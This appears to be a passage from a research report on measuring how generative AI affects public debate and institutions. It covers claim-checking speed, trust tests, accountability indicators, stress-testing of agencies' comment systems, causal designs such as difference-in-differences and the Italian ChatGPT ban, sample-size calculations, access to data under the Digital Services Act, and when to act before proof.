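Checking a claim usually takes more work than making it up. In California, the air authority's cybersecurity team spent time contacting people and still couldn't reach a conclusion, and investigators in several states had to work on the New Hampshire robocalls. To see whether institutions are keeping up, researchers could measure staff hours per claim checked, the median time from a false claim's appearance to its correction, and the share of the claim's audience that later saw the correction.

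The last figure matters most. If two million people saw a claim and 100,000 of them saw a correction published within six hours, the correction was fast but reached only 5% of the people who needed it. Researchers can calculate delays from the dates fact-checkers publish, but platforms hold most of the data on who saw what. Institutions can reduce the delay. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that during the Covid-19 pandemic, some agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with accurate and funny posts that people wanted to share.

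Trust is harder to interpret because people ought to distrust unreliable information. Long-running surveys measure how much people trust the news or their government, but a drop in trust could mean people have become more careful or have given up on telling true from false. A test with true and false news items can distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose people believe 70% of the true items and 30% of the false ones, a gap of 40 points. If they later believe 50% and 10%, they have become warier but can still tell true from false as well as before. If they believe 50% and 30%, the gap has halved and they have lost some of that ability. The items would have to be similarly difficult each time, and should include genuine recordings that someone has dismissed as fakes. The *Science* paper warns that false accusations of being a bot could discredit real people, and that some operators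 may want the public to discover their fake accounts because discovery also spreads doubt.

### Accountability and concentrated power

Strain can also build up inside government, where the public may not see it. Of the seven failure modes described earlier, unauditable authority, normative centralization and power concentration concern who makes decisions and who can challenge them. The data for measuring these three vary widely.

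| Indicator | How to measure it | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions nobody can reconstruct | Auditors try to rebuild a random sample from stored records | Very little |
| Decisions without a real appeal | Share open to human review; cost and length of an appeal | Appeal statistics are common but rarely separate AI-assisted decisions |
| Dependence on few suppliers | Effective number of suppliers of models, cloud services and chips | Partial, since contracts may not name the underlying model |
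| Governments' reliance on citizens | Taxes on work as a share of revenue; labour's share of national income; public employees and soldiers per 1,000 people | Good in many countries, over decades |

Appeal rates can mislead, because they are low both when decisions are good and when appealing is hopeless. A safer measure is to have independent officials decide a random sample of cases again and count how often they reach a different decision. Wrong decisions can do serious harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm led the authorities to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud and demand repayment, and the government eventually fell. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards has more than 3,100 entries on government functions, security and defence. That count can't replace an audit, because a decision that nobody can examine may never become a known incident.

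Court rulings provide another sign. Former US officials warn that judges may overturn agency actions if AI was used in the rulemaking, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A rise in such rulings would indicate problems at the agencies, but also that courts are still correcting errors.

The effective number used earlier for pension framings works equally well for suppliers. A government that gives four companies 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its AI contracts has about 1.9 effective suppliers by the Simpson form. But if all four run their products on the same developer's model, the government depends on one developer. The cloud services and chips may also come from very few companies. The government can also test its dependence by moving one service to a rival model for a week and recording what breaks.

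The figures on taxes and work are the most complete, but they are the least direct evidence of harm. They matter only if governments that need citizens less also listen to them less. Labour's share of national income can fall because of trade, ageing or a change in tax law, and even if AI caused the fall, citizens could still vote. If the share falls for a long time, analysts should therefore check whether policy has become less responsive to ordinary people, for example by comparing new laws with what different income groups wanted.

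### Two instruments that already exist

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries every year on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Its deliberation index combines expert ratings on five questions: whether political leaders give reasons for their positions, whether they appeal to the common good, whether they respect counterarguments, how widely they consult, and how broadly the public takes part in debate. The project usually seeks at least five experts per country for each question. A statistical model adjusts for experts who rate more strictly than others and gives each score an uncertainty range.

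V-Dem's scores provide a consistent record from long before chatbots, which few other measures do. They would probably register a collapse of public debate but miss a gradual narrowing, because a small change would fall within their range of uncertainty. Each annual score also arrives months after the events it covers. Polished AI-drafted speeches could inflate the experts' ratings, as they could inflate scores on the Discourse Quality Index. V-Dem is therefore best used as a check on the final outcome, alongside faster and more specific indicators.

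Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Companies must consider how their recommendation systems, advertising and moderation, along with fake accounts and automated manipulation, contribute to these risks. Independent auditors check whether the companies comply, and the companies later publish reports.

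This is one of the few legal duties that could cover the narrowing case, because it doesn't depend on a death or a discrete incident. But the Act doesn't define civic discourse, and each company chooses its own measures, so the reports are hard to compare across companies or years. Each company also assesses only its own service, a limitation shared by the EU's Code of Practice for AI models. The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of such a service or is itself designated.

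Requiring each platform to report a few figures would make the assessments much more useful. These could include the share of political post views that went to accounts the platform later removed for coordination, how long those accounts had been active, and how often its detectors wrongly flagged real people. Outside researchers would need access to the underlying data to check the figures.

### Load-testing an institution

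Most of these indicators show strain only after it has begun. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose stress-testing public institutions by using AI agents to simulate a flood of participation, much as engineers send artificial traffic to a website before a busy day. They ask, for example, at what volume a comment system can no longer separate useful contributions from noise.

A standard queueing model shows why it helps to know in advance. Suppose an appeals panel can decide an average of ten cases a week, and cases arrive at random and take random amounts of time. The average time from filing to decision is then 1/(10 − a) weeks, where a is the average number of new cases per week.

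| New cases per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| 11 | No limit; the backlog grows by about 52 cases a year |

When the number of cases rises 19%, from 8 to 9.5, the wait quadruples. A panel that seems to be keeping up may therefore be close to long delays.

Delay is only part of what a test should measure, because an agency could process everything on time and still miss the important points. A test of a comment system could run like this:

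1. Take the real submissions from a past consultation and set up the agency's actual staff limits, software and sorting rules.
2. Plant 20 substantive objections, including some that only one person makes and some in clumsy language.
3. Add AI-written submissions until the total is twice, ten times and a hundred times the original.
4. At each level, record staff hours, delay, and how many planted objections reach the summary that decision-makers read.
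5. Repeat the test with each defence the agency might use, such as a word limit or an AI summarizer, and count the genuine commenters whom it excludes or misrepresents.

If 18 of the 20 objections get through at normal volume but only 9 do at ten times that volume, the agency knows roughly when to change its procedure. It might also learn that its word limit saves time but disadvantages people who can't write concisely, and that its summarizer drops objections that only one person raised.

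The weakest part of such a test is the simulated public. AI agents tend to be too similar to one another, as Flechtner found in experiments on deliberation, so they may produce a flood that is easier to sort than a real one. An agency can reduce this problem by replaying a real surge, such as California's 20,000 comments, and checking that the simulation reproduces the delays and mistakes that occurred. Attackers will also adapt to whatever defence the agency chooses. The agency should repeat the test when new models appear, since a system that coped with earlier AI agents may not cope with newer ones.

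## Establish whether AI caused the change

Agencies can fall behind, and newspaper letters can grow more alike, for reasons unrelated to AI. To attribute such changes to AI, a researcher has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI system or its use. Nobody can observe that, so every method uses a comparison instead, and each comparison depends on an assumption that may be false.

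### Why simple comparisons mislead

Many trends people blame on chatbots began before chatbots existed. WashU's *Where Americans get and trust political information* (2026) describes AI tools as entering a market where trust in news organizations was already declining. Social media faced similar accusations. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common misperceptions, including the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

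Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is not much better. In *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a representative German survey from 2024, people who used AI for political information tended to be more interested in politics and to trust news more. If they also knew more about pensions, their interest might explain both the knowledge and the AI use. Hardly anyone is completely unexposed, either, because people who never open a chatbot still see AI answers above search results and read letters that others drafted with AI.

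This mutual influence, which statisticians call interference, can also spoil a randomized trial. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a power grid. Suppose engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations to see whether high demand causes blackouts. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If they raise it at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the control group. Both times the two groups look the same, so both trials would wrongly suggest that high demand doesn't cause blackouts.

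*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) draws a related distinction between local and global interventions. Taking one teenager off social media is local because the teenager's friends stay on it, but the worry is about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined. Likewise, a trial that takes chatbots away from 500 people can't recreate a public debate in which nobody uses chatbots.

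### Randomizing people and communities

Long trials on individuals are still the best way to learn what a system does to its users. In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments about basic income, Velez and colleagues had time to check whether the effect built up and whether a larger dose had a larger effect. They found no clear sign of buildup in weekly surveys. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further.

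A shorter trial tested AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the answers reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. A trial like this can't show how the news available to everyone would change if publishers lost so many visitors that they closed.

Randomizing whole communities captures more of these indirect effects, and medical researchers have long done this. *A Bayesian machine learning approach to direct and spillover effects* (2026) re-analyses a trial of deworming in Kenyan schools. In 1999, 27.2% of the pupils tested in schools that had begun treatment had moderate or heavy infections, compared with 52.2% in schools still waiting. About 18% of the pupils in the treated schools had taken no medicine, but they may have benefited because fewer classmates could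 infect them. If the trial had randomized pupils within each school, any such benefit would have improved the control group's results and made the treatment look less effective than it was.

Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people treated. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) gave health counselling to between 0% and 100% of households in 176 villages to see how untreated people changed as more of their neighbours took part. A similar study of AI could offer a free assistant to none, a quarter, half or all of the households in randomly chosen towns, then count the distinct arguments made at town meetings.

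Felton suggests that community trials could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. These trials depend on effects in one community spreading little to others, but towns share national media. Residents can also get a chatbot outside the trial, so it would measure the effect of extra use, not of AI as a whole.

### Comparing places before and after a launch

Companies often release a product in some places before others. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that have the product with the change in places that don't. For example, they could measure the effective number of framings in newspaper letters about the invented pension reform.

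| Regions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where writers adopt AI | 8.0 | 6.8 | −1.2 |
| Elsewhere | 8.1 | 7.7 | −0.4 |

The estimated effect is −1.2 − (−0.4) = −0.8 framings. It depends on the parallel-trends assumption that the adopting regions would also have lost 0.4 framings without adopting AI. The regions don't have to start at the same level. If local newspapers happened to close mainly in the adopting regions, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include any framings lost because of those closures.

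Researchers can test the assumption only indirectly. They can check whether the outcome followed similar trends in both groups of regions for several years before the launch. They can also repeat the calculation with a false launch date, which should give a result near zero.

Influence between regions also biases the estimate. If AI-drafted arguments spread to the other regions and caused half of the decline there, the true effect in the adopting regions is −1.0, and the method understates it. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) has the same problem. It compares articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that don't, and acknowledges that if ChatGPT affects both kinds, this method finds only the additional effect on the first.

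*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) applied the method to AI Overviews, which became standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The study compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. Average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article and from 624 to 557 per German one.

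The researchers assumed that visits to the English and German articles would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. Subtracting one fall from the other would be misleading, because the English articles started with nearly seven times as many visits. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives about 0.945, a relative loss of about 5.5%. The same comparison with French gave 4.8%.

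The loss among affected readers was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. But such estimates can change a lot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites an earlier figure of about 15% for English Wikipedia. Fewer visits also don't show that people know less, because some may have learned the same facts from Google's answer.

Evidence that AI caused a change is stronger when people did not choose the date on which they got access. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that American households that took up ChatGPT were making about 39% fewer conventional web searches 20 to 30 weeks later. But these households chose when to start, perhaps because their work or habits were already changing. The study therefore also used a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when people without an account gained ChatGPT's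 search feature. Among households already using ChatGPT, it caused no detectable overall change in conventional searches. Gaining a search feature is a smaller change than starting to use ChatGPT, so the two results answer slightly different questions, but the second is less likely to reflect the households' own plans.

### Studies of political argument and participation

When a product launches everywhere at once, researchers sometimes use an earlier year as the comparison. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) uses 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum to compare the change around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change around the same date in 2021.

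Liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores are so close together that this shift would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and toxic, so researchers who measured only hostility would have concluded that polarization was falling.

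The comparison assumes that late 2022 would otherwise have resembled late 2021, although 2022 had midterm elections. Wang and colleagues tested several false launch dates and found no sign of earlier polarization. However, when the false date was six months early, the less active commenters, who account for most of the effect, moved in the opposite direction, whereas no movement would have been reassuring. Their comments also grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and a longer comment has more chances to include one of the partisan phrases that the measure counts. Wang and colleagues also stress that the data show what people posted rather than what they believed.

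Evidence on participation is thinner. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) treats the 2023 launch of an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that creates a usable comparison. The paper reports that the tool changed the petitions' text but not how they fared, so inferring political consequences from the new wording would have been a mistake.

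### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A ban lets researchers study what changes when people lose access to AI. On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until the regulator allowed the service back on 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues find this ban useful because the regulator was enforcing privacy law, not reacting to the economy, so economic trends are unlikely to explain its timing. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

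*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output. Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. In its first working week, the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the ban.

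The ban is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect on public debate. If letters to Italian newspapers had become more varied that April, this would suggest that ChatGPT had been making them alike. But if they had not, we could conclude little, because the most eager users may have kept their access and four weeks is a short time to recover old habits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such studies to asking long-time Duolingo users to stop for a week. They would stay fluent even if they had learned the language from the app.

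Outages are even shorter, though they happen repeatedly. Researchers could check whether an agency receives fewer comments, or comments with more varied wording, in the hours when a popular chatbot is down. They would have to exclude outages caused by a rush of users during major political news, because the news could also change what people write.

### Baselines from before 2022

Old texts show how varied public argument was before November 2022, but people's opinions from that time were recorded only where someone ran a survey. The best surveys are panels, which question the same people repeatedly and so can show whether individuals changed their opinions. If the average changes between two separate samples, the cause may be that different people answered.

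Panel studies don't solve the problem that people choose whether to use AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) follows scientists before and after they appear to adopt language models. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average 0.38 years newer and less cited. This is evidence against the fear that AI sends everyone to the same famous papers. Hao and colleagues had earlier found that AI narrows science, but their evidence came mostly from older kinds of AI. However, starting a new project could lead a scientist both to adopt a chatbot and to read unfamiliar literature.

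The study's second test is less exposed to this problem because it uses a date that individual scientists did not choose. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, the median age of the papers that people reached through Bing fell by 0.18 years.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a one-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. This shift is 0.04 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. Each arm of the trial (the treatment group and the control group) needs

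n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² = 9,800 people.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, which is called its power.

Randomizing whole towns takes far more people, because residents of one town tend to resemble one another. The intracluster correlation measures how much. If it is 0.02 and researchers survey 200 people per town, they must multiply the sample by

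1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.98.

Each arm then needs about 48,800 people in 244 towns. This calculation uses the same correction that reduced 101 correlated voters to about nine independent ones. Surveying more people per town reduces the number of towns only a little, since each arm needs at least 9,800 × 0.02 = 196 towns however many residents answer.

About 19% of the people whom Velez and colleagues assigned to a group did not complete the final survey. To allow for dropouts at that rate, a trial that needs 9,800 people per arm should start with about 12,100. Surveying participants before the trial can greatly reduce the number needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required number by 64%, from 9,800 to about 3,500 per arm.

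A study of diversity is also limited by the number of groups it compares, because the effective number of arguments can only be calculated for a group. If the groups are towns, a study of 50,000 people in four towns would have only four observations.

### What a null result can show

A null result means that researchers did not detect an effect. Whether it is reassuring depends on which effects the data rule out. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports an informative null result. Posts asking for information rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to other forums, and the 95% confidence interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4%. That rules out a decline as large as the 25% drop on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but not the 2.6% decline that one earlier study reported.

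The voting result in the basic-income experiment is less reassuring. The estimated shift was 1 percentage point, but the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it includes a three-point shift, which would decide many elections.

Researchers should therefore state the smallest effect that matters before they see the data, since afterwards they could choose a threshold to suit the result. They can base the threshold on the consequences of an effect. Moving 1% of voters from one side to the other changes the margin by two points, so a 1% shift matters wherever many contests are decided by less than two points. To set a threshold for framings, a city could look at past consultations where the council later admitted missing an important objection, and see how few framings it had heard.

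Suppose the city settles on a loss of 0.5 framings. It could then read the results as follows.

| 95% interval for the change in framings | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.2 to +0.3 | No loss large enough to matter |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | A real loss, but too small to matter |
| −1.1 to +0.4 | Inconclusive |
| −1.2 to −0.4 | A real loss that may be large enough to matter |
| −1.3 to −0.6 | A loss large enough to matter |

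The estimate of −0.8 in the earlier example could belong in any of the last three rows, depending on how precise it is.

Even a precise null result applies only to the people, systems and period in the study. An average can also hide opposite or uneven effects. When ChatGPT's search feature reached existing users, conventional searches did not detectably change overall but fell by about 36% in households that had searched little before. Researchers should name such groups in advance, because testing 20 groups at the usual 5% level produces about one false positive on average. If people influence one another, a null result from a trial on individuals is weak evidence about the whole society, as the power-grid example shows.

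### Getting the data

Most of these designs require knowing who used which system and when. Companies have this information, while outsiders usually have to guess. Shi and colleagues reconstructed ChatGPT sessions from records of web addresses on desktop computers, but could not see what users had asked.

In Europe this may change. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI disclosed about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search in the EU. The company must meet the Act's additional duties, including the systemic-risk assessments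 described earlier, by January 2027.

Under Article 40 of the Act, vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks, though a company can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. Article 40(12) also covers researchers without that vetting, including those at nonprofits, but only for publicly accessible data, as Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* explains. Public data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chats are private. It may also be unclear how far the Act's duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

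Researchers often won't need the conversations themselves. They could ask for:

- the dates of launches, model changes and outages in each country;
- the share of users, not just of conversations, who discuss politics each month;
- the results of the company's own randomized tests;
- permission to survey consenting users in those tests.

The tests may be the most valuable item, because technology companies routinely try out changes on random groups of users. If a company added a survey to a test of whether a new model keeps people chatting, the test could also show whether the model makes them less willing to revise their views.

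Usage figures that companies publish voluntarily, like Anthropic's before the midterms, are useful for estimating exposure. But the companies choose the categories and dates, and the figures don't show what people later believed or did.

### A rule for combining the evidence

No single design avoids every problem, so a judgment about cause has to combine several. The evidence ladder can organize them.

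| Verdict | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Possible | Tests show that a system can have the effect, and enough people are exposed for it to matter |
| Probable | Also, a randomized trial shows that the mechanism works on people, and one credible comparison of whole populations points the same way |
| Established | Also, a second population study with different weaknesses agrees, the effect is large enough to matter, and researchers have tested the main rival explanations |

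The trial has to show that the mechanism works, but it doesn't have to show harm, because the same influence can help each person and hurt the group, as with the voters who all followed one source.

Each verdict applies to only one claim. The claim that Google's AI answers reduced visits to Wikipedia is probable, because a randomized trial found fewer clicks and the launch comparison found fewer visits. The claim that citizens know less as a result is only possible. A claim about institutions needs its own evidence, such as committee records showing that nobody raised an objection that had come up in every earlier hearing on the same subject.

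The second population study needs to have different weaknesses from the first, because studies can share errors just as voters can. Ten papers that compare Reddit before and after November 2022 would all be wrong if something else changed Reddit that month. A study of Italian letters during the ChatGPT ban would add more evidence than an eleventh Reddit comparison.

Several findings should lower confidence:

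- the trend began before people used the system;
- a false launch date produces a similar effect;
- heavier exposure doesn't produce a larger effect;
- the result disappears with another control group, or once researchers adjust for text length;
- the effect appears in one of many outcomes that nobody had named in advance.

None of these is decisive alone. Heavier exposure might add nothing, for example, if the first few conversations do all the work.

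This rule doesn't require a randomized trial on a whole society, which nobody is likely to run. Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer by combining several kinds of imperfect evidence, without assigning people to smoke for decades. Felton recommends the same approach for social media. But the effect of smoking was very large, which made rival explanations much easier to dismiss than they would be for a 5% loss of diversity.

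### Whether to act before proof

An established verdict can take years, and whether to wait for one depends on the burden of acting as well as on the evidence. Suppose a narrower debate would do 40 units of damage and a precaution would prevent half of it. If the precaution imposes a burden of 2 units, it is worth taking when the probability of the damage is above 2/20, or 10%. If the burden is 15 units, the probability must be above 75%. A "possible" harm can therefore justify a measure with a small burden, such as publishing usage data, but a more burdensome measure needs stronger evidence.

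The case for acting early is stronger when harm is irreversible, because proof would come too late to help. But precautions can be irreversible too. A government that gains the power to correct public debate may not give it up, and its officials could justify keeping it by citing harms that nobody can disprove. Early measures should therefore expire unless legislators renew them. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology* summarizes a chapter of the World Happiness Report 2026 that weighs the risk that strict rules hold back useful technology against the risk that inaction lets harm continue.

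In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) propose testing remedies once there is "minimum viable evidence", while research on the cause continues. At present, people often demand proof of harm before anyone may test a remedy. According to the University of Cambridge, panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the evidence threshold, which would be lower if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests.

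Lowering the threshold for secretive companies could lead to action against a harmless product. But it would also remove an incentive to block research, because companies would no longer benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. Occasional mistakes seem acceptable, since the action at this stage would be a test and not a ban.

Some precautions also produce evidence. A regulator could ask a company to release a major new feature in randomly chosen regions three months before the rest. This would limit early damage and allow a fair comparison between regions, though the company would lose some revenue and three months is too short to reveal slow effects. Baseline surveys are even cheaper, but they have to be done before the feature is released, and therefore before anyone can prove it causes harm.
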